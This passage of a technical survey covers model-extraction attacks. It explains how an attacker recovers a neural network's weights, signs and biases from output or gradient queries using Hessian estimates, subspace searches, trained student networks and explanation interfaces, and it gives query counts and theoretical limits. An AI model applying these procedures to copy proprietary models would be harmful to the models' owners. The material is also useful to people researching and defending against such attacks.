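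E[(xxᵀ − I) f(x)] = E[∇²f(x)].

Here E means the average over standard normal inputs and I is the identity matrix. The left side uses only inputs and outputs. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂, the entry in row 1 and column 2 is the average of x₁²x₂², which is 1, the correct second derivative. Li's formula from the previous section is the same identity, because subtracting the mean output has the same effect as subtracting I.

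The proof integrates by parts. The normal density p(x) is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), and its second derivatives are (x_i x_k − δ_ik) p(x), where δ_ik is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. Each integration by parts moves one derivative from f to p and changes the sign. Two of them restore the sign, and the boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero so quickly:

∫ (∂_i∂_k f) p dx = ∫ f (∂_i∂_k p) dx = ∫ f (x_i x_k − δ_ik) p dx.

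The right side of Stein's identity is a single matrix, Σ c_j w_j w_jᵀ, where c_j is neuron j's average coefficient. Like any single Hessian, it can't identify the individual weight vectors, but it does determine their span if they are linearly independent and no c_j is zero.

Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies showed how to get many different matrices from the same samples. Let u be a smooth bump function, positive in one region of the input space and zero outside it. Integration by parts again shows that the average of f(x) ∇²u(x)/p(x) equals ∫ u(x) ∇²f(x) dx, a weighted total of the Hessians in that region. Moving the bump to another region changes the neurons' coefficients, giving a different mixture.

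Stein's identity also extends beyond normally distributed inputs. *Score Function Features for Discriminative Learning* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2014) replaces xxᵀ − I with the second-order score function ∇²p(x)/p(x), where p is the input density. The two are identical for the standard normal density. If the density is unknown, one can estimate the score function from inputs alone.

The density has to be smooth and fall to zero at its boundary. For inputs spread evenly over a ball, ∇²p is zero inside the ball, so the formula returns zero for any network. Bump functions avoid this problem because they reach zero before the boundary. Discrete inputs, such as words, have no density to differentiate, so neither approach applies to them directly.

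The main drawback of averaging is that it needs many samples. If the averaged terms have a standard deviation of about 1, the error after N samples is about 1/√N. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples, and reducing it to 2·10⁻⁸ takes about 2.5·10¹⁵. With chosen inputs and 64-bit outputs, four queries are enough to measure a mixed second derivative with an error of about 2·10⁻⁸.

Fornasier and colleagues prove that a sample size growing as m²/ε² is enough for passive sampling, where ε is the error allowed in the space spanned by the matrices w_jw_jᵀ. The bound also contains constants that can depend on the input dimension d. For the similar task of estimating gradients, they work out a simple case with one neuron and inputs spread evenly over a ball. In that case, the constants contribute a factor of at least (d + 1)², which is 4,225 for d = 64.

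Random sampling does have one advantage. Noise that averages to zero cancels out over many samples, and no division by h² amplifies it.

### Interfaces that return gradients

Some tools explain a prediction by showing how strongly each input coordinate affects it. For pictures, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the important pixels. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. An interface that returns it makes Hessians much cheaper, since two gradients give a whole column:

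column i of H ≈ [∇f(x + he_i) − ∇f(x − he_i)] / (2h).

A full Hessian then takes 2d gradient queries. For d = 64, that is 128 queries instead of 8,193. If the tool explains only one output at a time, each additional output takes another 2d queries.

Differencing gradients is also more accurate than differencing outputs, because the formula divides by h rather than h². *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) derives the error terms for gradients of a training loss, and the same algebra applies to gradients with respect to inputs. With constants set to one, the error is h² + τ/h, which is smallest at h = (τ/2)^(1/3). In 64-bit arithmetic, the minimum error is about 4·10⁻¹¹, compared with 2·10⁻⁸ from outputs alone.

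*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines how much a model's input gradients reveal when they are given as explanations. One gradient query recovers a linear model f(x) = w·x, because its gradient is w. The paper also proves a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and linearly independent weight vectors. The gradient of such a network stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a neuron switches on or off, then jumps by ±v_j w_j, where w_j is the neuron's weight vector and v_j is its output weight.

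The two-neuron ReLU network from the first section shows the jump, even though it has a bias. Its gradient is (1, 8) at the input (1, 1) and (−2, 2) at (0, −0.5), where the first neuron is off. The difference is (3, 6), which is the first neuron's output weight, 3, multiplied by its weight vector, (1, 2).

The algorithm picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find each jump along it. It then solves 2m linear equations to determine the signs. With high probability, it reproduces the network's function exactly using on the order of m log m queries. Doing this from outputs alone would take at least on the order of dm queries, since the network has about dm unknown weights and each output is a single number.

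Their experiments tested copying rather than parameter recovery. They trained target networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), then trained copies on separate pictures to match either the target's outputs alone or both its outputs and gradients. They measured the copies' accuracy on test pictures.

| Target and test | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
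|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-layer network, matching the target's accuracy | 1 | about 1,000 |
| MNIST, convolutional network, 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, reconstruction | 100 | 10,000 |

For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. They helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the target was a VGG11. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input, as SmoothGrad does, made practically no difference.

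Attackers need fewer queries when they can see gradients, partly because each answer contains more numbers. One gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840, while 1,000 queries to a ten-class output return 10,000. The attacker sends far fewer queries but doesn't necessarily receive far less information.

*MEGEX* (2021) extended the attack to someone with no pictures. The attacker trains a second network to generate useful inputs, which requires the target's gradients. Earlier attacks had to estimate these from many outputs, whereas MEGEX takes them from the explanations. On CIFAR-10 the copy reached 92.3% accuracy, against 80.6% for the earlier method. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, reports that MEGEX needed 2.5 million queries to match what the earlier method achieved with 20 million. It cautions that query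 counts this large don't show that every gradient interface is easy to exploit. It also notes that processed gradients, including SmoothGrad, worked less well on CIFAR-10 than on simpler pictures, so the 2018 experiments' finding of no difference doesn't hold generally.

Explanations that aren't derivatives may reveal much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that copy a model with the help of LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Across five types of classifier and six tabular datasets, using the scores to decide which features to change gave no systematic advantage over choosing at random. LIME also returns the edges of the ranges into which it divides each feature's values, and these improved the copies' agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges depend only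 on the tool's background data, not on the model, and the attackers got similar gains by computing edges from their own data.

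## How are the individual weights, signs and biases worked out from the Hessians?

Two exact Hessians are enough to find linearly independent weight directions, but measured Hessians contain errors, and any single pair may separate some neurons poorly. The 2018 method of Fornasier and colleagues therefore searches the space spanned by many Hessians for the matrices w_j w_jᵀ. Later papers use the same approach with improved searches. Further steps find the signs and lengths of the weight vectors, the biases and the output weights.

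### Finding the space of matrices

Take the weight vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and the Hessians H_1 and H_2 from the earlier example, and add a third Hessian, H_3, in which the neurons' coefficients are −1 and 2. Writing the rows of each Hessian one after the other gives three vectors:

H_1 → (2.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64)

H_2 → (2.08, 1.44, 1.44, 1.92)

H_3 → (−0.28, 0.96, 0.96, 1.28)

Each flattened Hessian is a combination of w_1w_1ᵀ, which flattens to (1, 0, 0, 0), and w_2w_2ᵀ, which flattens to (0.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64), so all three lie in one plane. In a larger network, the flattened Hessians have d² entries and lie in a space of dimension m.

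A singular value decomposition of the matrix whose columns are the flattened Hessians finds this space. It gives perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the columns extend along it. In the example the singular values are 4.32, 1.87 and 0, so the first two directions span the plane. If the measured entries are off by about 0.01, the zero becomes a number of roughly that size, and the third direction contains only noise. In general, the attacker keeps the m directions with the largest singular values. Fornasier and colleagues assume in their 2022 paper that the attacker knows m, but if the errors are small, the attacker could also infer m from the drop after the m-th singular value.

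The m-th singular value also limits the error in the space, which is at most roughly the total error in the Hessians divided by that value. If one neuron's coefficient hardly varies independently of the others, the m-th singular value is small and noise can hide the corresponding direction. Collecting more than m Hessians at random inputs reduces this risk. Fornasier and colleagues used about 3,900 Hessians in their largest experiment, on a network with 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons.

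Most matrices in the space combine several of the matrices w_j w_jᵀ. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the rank of a combination equals the number of its nonzero coefficients, so the only rank-one matrices in the space are multiples of a single w_j w_jᵀ. In the example, 3H_1 − H_2 has rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), which is 5w_1w_1ᵀ, and 2H_2 − H_1 is 5w_2w_2ᵀ. An attacker doesn't know the neurons' coefficients, so they can't calculate these combinations directly and have to search for them by rank alone.

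### Searching among matrices

The 2018 method searches the space for the matrix of Frobenius norm 1 with the largest top singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The top singular value of a matrix with norm 1 can therefore reach 1 only when all the others are zero, which means the matrix has rank one. After scaling to norm 1, the top singular value is 0.979 for H_1, 0.987 for H_2 and exactly 1 for 3H_1 − H_2.

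Fornasier and colleagues gave a simple version of the search in 2019:

1. Start from a random matrix M of size 1 in the space, and replace it with −M if its largest eigenvalue in absolute value is negative.
2. Compute the eigenvector u that belongs to the largest eigenvalue.
3. Add a multiple of u uᵀ to M, which strengthens that eigenvalue relative to the others.
4. The sum usually lies outside the space, so replace it with the nearest matrix inside, rescale that to size 1, and return to step 2.

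The largest eigenvalue provably rises with every step until M stops changing. The last u is then the estimate of a weight direction. Small errors can badly disturb an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is close to another one, but the search avoids this problem because it ends at a matrix with one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest near 0.

The 2018 proof covers weight vectors that are nearly perpendicular. For other linearly independent weight vectors, a first step called whitening makes them perpendicular by changing the input coordinates. Whitening needs a matrix G from the space, with all eigenvalues positive. If G = UDUᵀ is its eigenvalue decomposition, the attacker queries f(Wᵀx) instead of f(x), where W = D^(−1/2)Uᵀ. The new network's weight vectors are Ww_j, and Ww_1 and Ww_2 are perpendicular when w_1ᵀG⁻¹w_2 = 0. In the example, H_1 can serve as G, since w_1ᵀH_1⁻¹ = (0.5, −0.375) and its product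 with w_2 is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A badly chosen G amplifies errors, so the method searches the space for a better one.

The search can also stop at a local maximum that does not have rank one. The 2019 paper shows that such false results are easy to recognise if the weight directions are nearly perpendicular. Let δ be the error in the space, and let ν measure how far the directions are from perpendicular, with zero meaning exactly perpendicular. If 38δ + 13ν is below 1/4 and the top eigenvalues are not tied, the square of the top singular value at any local maximum is either at least 1 − 38δ − 13ν or at most 38δ + 13ν. With δ = 0 and ν = 0.01, for instance, it is either at least 0.87 or at most 0.13. The search can also avoid false maxima well outside the theorem's range, as it does for the two weight vectors in the example, which have ν = 0.6.

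### Searching among vectors

Fiedler and colleagues replaced the matrix search with a search over unit vectors u, known as the subspace power method. They score each u by finding the matrix in the space closest to u uᵀ, called its projection, and squaring that matrix's size.

The matrix u uᵀ has size 1 and its projection can't be larger, so no score exceeds 1. If u is a weight direction, u uᵀ is in the space, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the score is 1. Conversely, a score of 1 means u uᵀ lies in the space. Since u uᵀ has rank one, u must then be a weight direction or its negative, provided the space contains no other rank-one matrices.

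In the example, the score is 1 − (25/17) sin²α sin²β, where α and β are the angles between u and the two weight vectors. It equals 1 only when α or β is 0 or 180 degrees. The vector (0, 1) scores 0.47, and the direction halfway between the two weight vectors scores 0.94.

To climb towards a maximum, the method repeatedly replaces u with

u + 2γ P(u uᵀ)u, rescaled to length one,

where P is the projection onto the space and γ is a step size. The added term points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Take γ = 2, the value in the 2022 experiments, and start from u = (0, 1). The matrix P(u uᵀ) has rows (0, 0.353) and (0.353, 0.471), so the new vector is (0, 1) + 4·(0.353, 0.471) = (1.41, 2.88), which rescales to (0.44, 0.90). This one step reduces the angle to w_2 from 37 degrees to 11, and the next two reduce it to 5 and then 3.

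The two searches are closely related. When the matrix search stops, the score of its eigenvector u equals the square of the top singular value. The vector search needs less computation because it updates d numbers instead of a d-by-d matrix and doesn't compute an eigenvector at every step. Fiedler and colleagues also found its behaviour under errors easier to analyse.

The vector search can also stop at false maxima when there are many neurons, but their scores are low. For random weight directions, the 2022 analysis shows that exactly 2m local maxima score above 1/2 when m is small enough compared with d² and the Hessians are accurate enough. These maxima are close to the m weight directions and their negatives, with an error of at most the square root of the error in the space. The attacker can therefore discard any run that ends with a score below 1/2. Random unit vectors score well below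 this threshold on average, at most (2m + d)/(d(d + 2)), which is less than 0.1 with 50 inputs and 100 neurons.

Each successful run returns one direction, so the attacker has to repeat the search from new random starting points. If every neuron is equally likely to turn up, this is the coupon collector's problem of how many packets a collector must open to get every card in a set. Finding all m neurons takes about m ln m + 0.58m runs on average, or 29 for ten neurons and 7,500 for a thousand. The 2022 experiments used 5m ln m runs, which leaves a margin for bad luck. Runs that find the same neuron return slightly different vectors, sometimes with opposite signs. Fiedler and colleagues flip each vector so that its first entry isn't negative, sort the vectors into m groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and take the centre of each group.

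### Signs and biases

The 2022 method finds the signs and biases for networks of the form f(x) = Σ φ(w_j·x + b_j), where the weight vectors have length one and the output weights are all 1. Fixing the output weights removes the sign ambiguity of tanh networks, because flipping the signs of w_j and b_j would require an output weight of −1 to keep the function the same. A wrong sign therefore gives a different function, which queries can detect.

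The method measures how f curves along each recovered direction, starting from the input 0. Let u_1, …, u_m be the recovered directions, with w_k = s_k u_k for unknown signs s_k. The second and third derivatives along u_l are

Σ φ''(b_k)(u_k·u_l)² and Σ s_k φ'''(b_k)(u_k·u_l)³, with k running from 1 to m.

Squaring removes the sign from the first sum, but it remains in the second. The directions are known, so each set of m measurements gives m linear equations. One set determines φ''(b_k) and the other determines s_k φ'''(b_k). Each derivative takes only a few queries because the input moves along a single line.

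Suppose the network is tanh(w_1·x + 0.2) + tanh(w_2·x − 0.3), and the search returned u_1 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (−0.6, −0.8), the second with the wrong sign. The second derivatives along u_1 and u_2 are −0.187 and 0.397, which gives the equations

C_1 + 0.36C_2 = −0.187 and 0.36C_1 + C_2 = 0.397.

Their solution is C_1 = −0.379 and C_2 = 0.533, and these are the values of tanh'' at 0.2 and −0.3. The biases follow by inverting tanh''. The third derivatives are −1.992 and 1.731, and the equations

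D_1 − 0.216D_2 = −1.992 and −0.216D_1 + D_2 = 1.731

give D_1 = −1.70 and D_2 = 1.36. The third derivative of tanh is negative near zero, so D_1 has the expected sign and D_2 doesn't. This shows that u_2 points the wrong way.

The step works only if the biases lie in a range where φ'' is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. For tanh, that range is about −0.6 to 0.6. Over a wider range, the same measurement can fit two biases. For example, tanh'' is −0.65 at both 0.4 and 0.98.

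These estimates contain errors from the directions and the measured derivatives, so the last step refines the biases by gradient descent. The attacker builds a copy of the network from the recovered values, compares its outputs with the target's on random inputs, and adjusts the m biases to reduce the mean squared difference. Near the true biases, this difference is approximately quadratic, with a single minimum, provided that the weight directions are incoherent. Fornasier and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a bias error that starts below a multiple of 1/√m shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a level determined by the remaining errors in the directions. If all the direction errors point the same way, the theory doesn't guarantee any improvement over the first estimates, but the errors didn't align like this in their experiments.

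The whole procedure recovered all weights and biases of tanh networks with random weights and biases between −0.5 and 0.5. It did so in all ten repetitions at every size tested, up to 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, although the results were less accurate for the widest networks with few inputs. Every run took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Training a network of the same shape to imitate the target worked when there were few neurons, but at 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons it failed even with 50 minutes of training and several learning rates. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because training used 6.25 million of the target's answers, while measuring the Hessians with centred differences takes 10 to 20 million queries.

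### Lengths and output weights

Real networks have weight vectors of different lengths and output weights other than 1. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, an attacker can isolate each neuron by moving the input in a direction that affects no other neuron. In the example, p = (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to w_2 and satisfies w_1·p = 1. Along the inputs tp, the second neuron's contribution is constant, so only the first neuron changes the output.

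Suppose this neuron is 3 tanh(2w_1·x + 0.5). The output along the line is 3 tanh(2t + 0.5) plus a constant. The curve rises by 6 in total, which is twice the output weight, so the output weight is 3. Its steepest slope is also 6, which is the output weight times the length of the weight vector, so the length is 2. The steepest point is at t = −0.25, which gives a bias of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. These values are determined only up to the usual sign flip of a tanh neuron. The 2018 method also recovers each neuron's response as a separate function, and doesn't need to know the activation in advance.

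This isolation is impossible with more neurons than inputs, because no direction is perpendicular to all the other weight vectors. Instead, the lengths, biases and output weights can be fitted to further queries by least squares, with the directions held fixed. For a network with 50 inputs, 1,000 neurons and one output, this means fitting 3,000 numbers rather than all 52,000 parameters. Fiedler and colleagues complete their networks this way, including ones with several layers. The fit converged consistently in their experiments, but they have no proof that it must.

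### Reading weights off trained copies

*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) recovers the weights of a target network, the teacher, by training other networks, the students, to imitate it. Such training doesn't normally recover the weights. A student of the same size as the teacher often gets stuck in a poor local minimum, but one with four times as many hidden neurons reliably reaches an error close to zero, because a wider network has many more ways of computing the same function.

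The next step is to identify which student neurons correspond to teacher neurons. If the student matches the teacher exactly, each teacher neuron must appear in it at least once, up to the sign flips and rescaling that the activation allows. Several identical student neurons may together replace one teacher neuron, with output weights that add up to its own. The contributions of the remaining neurons sum to zero, a constant or, for activations such as ReLU and GELU, a linear function.

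Training never reaches an error of exactly zero, so these patterns are only approximate. Martinelli and colleagues therefore train several students from different random starting points. Copies of the teacher's neurons appear in every student, while the extra neurons differ between students. A clustering algorithm groups similar weight vectors from all the students and discards groups that are too small or whose vectors aren't aligned closely enough. Each remaining group becomes one neuron, and a final round of training adjusts the resulting network. The recovered layers had less than 10% more neurons than the teacher's. The method doesn't require knowing the teacher's width, and it works for all common activations, including ReLU.

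It succeeded on networks with up to 256 hidden neurons trained on the MNIST digits. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tried a teacher with 512 hidden neurons and about 407,000 parameters. When they queried it with the 60,000 MNIST training pictures, the students matched its answers with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ but recovered the wrong weights. On pictures of clothing, their error was about 5. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues then tried other sets of queries and measured the cosine distance between true and recovered weight vectors, which is 0 for parallel vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones.

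| Queries | Number | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 60,000 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| With rotated pictures | 180,000 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| Collages of nine pictures | 180,000 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| Collages with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 2·10⁻⁴ |
| Pictures with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 3·10⁻⁸ | 3·10⁻⁷ |

Rotations and plain collages recovered most neurons but missed some completely. One-sided noise either raises every pixel of a picture by a random amount between 0 and 1 or lowers every pixel by such an amount. It recovered all 512 neurons, with a largest direction error of about 0.05 degrees. Ordinary noise between −1 and 1, which raises some pixels and lowers others, failed.

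Beiser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the noise changes the input to each neuron's activation function. For a weight vector of length one, ordinary noise typically changes this input by about 0.6, because its effects across the 784 pixels largely cancel. One-sided noise shifts the input on average by half the sum of the weights, which can be as much as 14 if the weights all have the same sign. Larger changes move the input through the curved part of the activation function, where the neuron's output provides the most information about its weights. The Hessian methods also need inputs at which the activation function curves.

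When both the teacher's training and the queries used only 5,000 pictures, the students recovered at most 32 neurons without added noise and 256 with one-sided noise. Combining the noise with collages raised the maximum to 512, where the teacher had about 80 times as many parameters as there were original pictures.

Training students can take far fewer queries than estimating Hessians when the input is large. With 784 inputs, even the finite-difference scheme with the fewest queries needs 308,505 for a single Hessian, more than the 180,000 that recovered the whole 512-neuron network. Students can also be trained on inputs that aren't close together, and the student experiments used a network trained on a real task, whereas the 2022 tests used random weights. But Expand-and-Cluster requires training several large networks, with no guarantee that they will reach a sufficiently small error.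 Its failures are also harder to detect. In the Hessian search, a false direction gets a low score, but the students that recovered the wrong weights had a small training error, and the problem showed up only in tests on different pictures.

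## How many neurons can be recovered, and what must be true of the network?

The Hessian searches work only if every rank-one matrix in the space of Hessians comes from a neuron. This condition fails when the network has too many neurons for its number of inputs. Even with few enough neurons, the weight directions must be far enough apart, and each neuron's activation must have a nonzero second derivative at some of the inputs the attacker tries.

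### The counting limit

A symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, which is 1,275 for d = 50. Each neuron adds one matrix w_j w_jᵀ to the space, so 1,275 neurons with random weights fill the whole space of symmetric matrices. Then uuᵀ lies in the space for every direction u, so every direction gets the top score of 1 and the score no longer distinguishes weight vectors from other vectors.

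False rank-one matrices appear with slightly fewer neurons. With m neurons, a symmetric matrix must satisfy d(d + 1)/2 − m linear equations to lie in the space. A direction u has only d − 1 free numbers, so the weight directions are normally the only solutions if there are at least d equations. There are enough equations up to m = d(d − 1)/2, or 1,225 neurons for 50 inputs. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, use the same limit for vectors in general position.

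The count also applies inside any smaller subspace. If three weight vectors lie in a common plane and no two are parallel, their outer products span the three-dimensional space of symmetric matrices on that plane, so every direction in the plane scores 1, even if the network has 1,000 inputs. If all the weight vectors lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, the limit is 190 neurons, whatever d is. Extra outputs don't raise the limit, because the Hessians of all outputs lie in the same space.

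The d²/2 limit applies to methods that keep only the space the Hessians span and discard which input each Hessian came from, although Fornasier and colleagues describe it as a limit on all methods that use second-order tensors. The Hessians at all possible inputs, each matched to its input, determine a network's function up to an affine term. For an irreducible tanh network, this fixes the weight directions at any width, but the known searches don't use the match between Hessians and inputs.

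### A guarantee for more neurons than inputs

The 2018 proof covered at most d neurons. Fornasier and colleagues extended the guarantee to almost the order of d² in 2022, and Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, give the journal version. The theorem concerns networks of the form Σ φ(w_j·x + b_j) with weight vectors of length one, whose directions are random. It applies if m is at least d, d is large enough and

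C m log² m ≤ d²,

where C is an unspecified constant that depends on the activation. With high probability, the method then recovers all weights and biases to any desired accuracy, provided the derivatives are accurate enough. It uses on the order of d m² log² m queries. This number comes from needing about m + (m² log m)/d Hessians, each of which takes on the order of d² queries, plus another logarithmic factor to make failure unlikely.

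If C were 1, the theorem would cover up to 112 neurons for 50 inputs, less than a tenth of the counting limit.

The proof assumes random directions because they are incoherent, meaning that their pairwise dot products are small. Two random unit vectors in 50 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.14 in absolute value, so they are about 82 degrees from parallel. Among m random unit vectors in d dimensions, even the closest pair has a squared dot product of at most about (log m)/d. The proof also requires that small groups of the vectors are nearly perpendicular and that the matrices w_j w_jᵀ are far from linearly dependent. It would work for any weights with these properties, but the paper establishes them only for random directions.

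The activation must have three bounded derivatives and must not be a polynomial of degree four or less. The step that finds the biases also requires the activation's second derivative to be strictly monotonic over the range of the biases. Fornasier and colleagues report that this holds within about ±1.5 for the sigmoid and ±0.6 for tanh, but the sigmoid's second derivative is monotonic only within ±1.32.

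GELU and SiLU fail the last condition however small the biases are, because their second derivatives are symmetric around zero. A neuron with weights w and bias b therefore has the same second and third derivatives as one with −w and −b. As the first section explained, the two versions differ only by a linear term, so first derivatives contain the missing information. But these terms add up across neurons to a single linear function with d + 1 coefficients, so solving linear equations for the signs works only up to about d neurons. For a wider network, the attacker would have to search through combinations of signs. The part of the proof that finds the directions doesn't need the last condition.

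The attacker must also know m and receive noiseless answers. According to the 2025 version, averages over noisy random samples could replace the chosen queries when estimating the space of Hessians, but this would take more samples, as described earlier.

The last assumption is the earlier condition that Hessians at random inputs vary in m independent ways. The theorem requires α, which measures the weakest of these variations, to be positive. The 2025 version states that the proof sketched in 2022 can be made rigorous for random networks, with an α that doesn't shrink as d and m grow, but the theorem still assumes the condition.

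### How measurement error limits the weights

Let ε be the error in the measured derivatives. The theorem bounds the error in every weight direction by

C (m/α)^(1/4) ε^(1/2).

This is the square root of the error in the space of Hessians, which is at most a multiple of √(m/α) ε. Having 16 times as many neurons, or an α 16 times smaller, doubles the error bound. Each additional correct digit in the weights requires two more in the derivatives, or about four more in the outputs if the derivatives are estimated by finite differences.

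With constants set to one, 1,000 neurons and ε = 2·10⁻⁸, the best value for 64-bit outputs, the bound is about 8·10⁻⁴. This would be precise enough for most purposes. But the guarantee for the biases requires much smaller derivative errors, because it needs ε to be at most about

√d / (m^(9/2) log^(3/2) m),

again with constants set to one. For 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is about 10⁻¹⁴, which finite differences in 64-bit arithmetic can't reach.

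The experiments suggest that these requirements are far too pessimistic. Fornasier and colleagues used a finite-difference step of 0.01, which causes errors many orders of magnitude above 10⁻¹⁴, and still recovered the biases. For their largest network, they used 3,900 Hessians, while the theorem requires about 139,000 with its constants set to one. Finding the weight directions took at most 112 seconds.

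The tested networks had widths m = 0.4d^β, with β between 0.5 and 2. Fornasier and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower for the widest networks with few inputs because random vectors in few dimensions are less reliably spread out and because the width is closer to the counting limit. At d = 50, 1,000 neurons are 82% of the limit of 1,225, whereas at d = 10, 40 neurons would be 89% of the limit of 45. They describe recovery as successful up to the limit, but their widths stop at 0.4d², so the experiments at d = 50 don't test widths above 1,000.

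### What the data determine and what a computer can find

Even when only one set of weights fits the data, finding it may take too long. Fiedler and colleagues point out that identifying a network is NP-hard in general, and training one is NP-complete. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of such problems in polynomial time, where the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. But the hardness proofs use specially constructed instances, and typical networks could be much easier to identify.

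Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, give evidence that random networks can be hard to recover too. They consider activations φ(z) = a_0 + a_1 z + a_3 z³ and random weight vectors that sum to nearly zero. The outputs then depend on the weights almost entirely through the third-order tensor T = Σ w_j ⊗ w_j ⊗ w_j, so recovering the weights means decomposing T. They conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can decompose T when m is well above d^(3/2) (about 354 for d = 50). If they are right, then for m between d^(3/2) and d², no such algorithm can predict the network's output noticeably better than always guessing the average, even with unlimited data.

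Making a functional copy is no easier than recovering the parameters in this setting. Mondelli and Montanari prove that a copy with a similar number of neurons predicts poorly unless some of its weight vectors correlate with the true ones. They also trained networks with the activation tanh(5z/2) on 5 million samples with 50 inputs. Learning became harder as the number of neurons rose from 50 to 350 and then 2,500. The copies predicted well only when they had learned the weights accurately.

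Fornasier and colleagues cite the 2018 result as evidence that recovery is hard in the range they study, yet their experiments succeeded with 1,000 neurons and 50 inputs. The cubic activation in the 2018 result explains much of the apparent conflict. Its second derivative is 6a_3 z, so without biases the Hessian at x is 6a_3 Σ (w_j·x) w_j w_jᵀ. This is linear in x, so the Hessians at all inputs span at most d dimensions, and a network with more than d neurons fails the condition on varied Hessians. The theorem of Fornasier and colleagues also directly excludes cubic activations.

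For a cubic network, the number of distinct entries in T limits how many neurons can be recovered, regardless of computing time. With 50 inputs, T has 22,100 distinct entries and each unit-length weight vector has 49 free parameters, so T can't determine more than 451 neurons.

An activation such as tanh reveals more. Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, studied the task of finding one slightly larger term in a sum of random rank-one tensors of order k. Polynomials of low degree in the tensor's entries succeed when the number of terms is well below d^(k/2) and fail when it is well above. These polynomials represent many known algorithms but not all, so their failure above the threshold is evidence that the problem is hard, not a proof. The threshold is d^(3/2) for third-order tensors and d² for fourth-order tensors. A space of Hessians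 contains fourth-order information, because the projection onto it has one entry for every combination of four coordinates. The relevant threshold for tanh networks is therefore d², the same order as the counting limit.

If the Hessians are exact, an efficient algorithm exists for much of this range. *Computing linear sections of varieties* (Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) gives an algorithm for finding rank-one matrices in a given space. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but the algorithm solves it in polynomial time for almost all spaces that are not too large.

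A nonzero matrix has rank one exactly when its entries satisfy v_ab v_cd − v_ad v_cb = 0 for all pairs of rows and columns. The algorithm writes the unknown matrix as a combination of known matrices in the space, with coefficients c_1, …, c_m, so each condition becomes a quadratic equation in these coefficients. It then treats every product c_i c_k as a separate unknown, which makes the equations linear. A version of the two-Hessian eigenvector method then recovers the true rank-one matrices from the solutions. For 50 inputs and 400 neurons, the linear system has 520,625 independent equations in 80,200 unknowns.

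For symmetric matrices, the proof covers up to d(d − 1)/6 neurons. Dastidar and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm works up to about d²/√6 and give a computer-assisted proof for d up to 21 when every matrix in the space comes from a rank-one term, as it does here. In their tests below the limit, the largest error was about 2·10⁻¹⁵. In tests one dimension above it, at least one recovered matrix was always more than 20 degrees from the true one.

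| Limit on the number of neurons m | Formula | d = 50 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessians fill the space of symmetric matrices | d(d + 1)/2 | 1,275 | 307,720 |
| Only neurons produce rank-one matrices | d(d − 1)/2 | 1,225 | 306,936 |
| Algebraic algorithm, conjectured | about d²/√6 | 1,020 | about 250,900 |
| Algebraic algorithm, proved | d(d − 1)/6 | 408 | 102,312 |
| Theorem for wide networks, if C = 1 | m log² m = d² | 112 | about 7,700 |
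| Linearly independent weights | d | 50 | 784 |

Johnston and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, and Dastidar and colleagues list robustness to noise as an open problem when the space contains rank-one matrices to recover. The vector search of Fornasier and colleagues tolerates errors, but they have no bound on how many restarts it needs when m is much larger than d. They trace this difficulty to a gap in their theorem, which doesn't show how often a random start reaches a true maximum instead of a false one. *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (Kileel, Klock and Pereira, 2021) proves that no false maxima exist when m is at most on the order of d and the weights satisfy suitable conditions.

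False maxima seem to be rare in practice. *Subspace power method for symmetric tensor decomposition* (2019) describes an experiment with 10,000 random starts for each number of components. The results suggest that the search almost always finds a true component as long as the number of components stays below a fixed fraction of the counting limit. The paper also reports a false maximum with only five components in four dimensions, so false maxima can occur even in small problems.

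### What goes wrong in trained networks

Training doesn't produce random weights, so neither the theorem for wide networks nor the hardness result of Mondelli and Montanari applies to trained networks. The algebraic algorithm works for all weights outside a negligible set, but trained weights can be close enough to that set for small errors to ruin the result. The 2018 guarantee is still useful if the trained weights are far enough from linear dependence. Experiments, including the tests on transformer layers described later, are therefore the main way to find out whether recovery works on a trained network.

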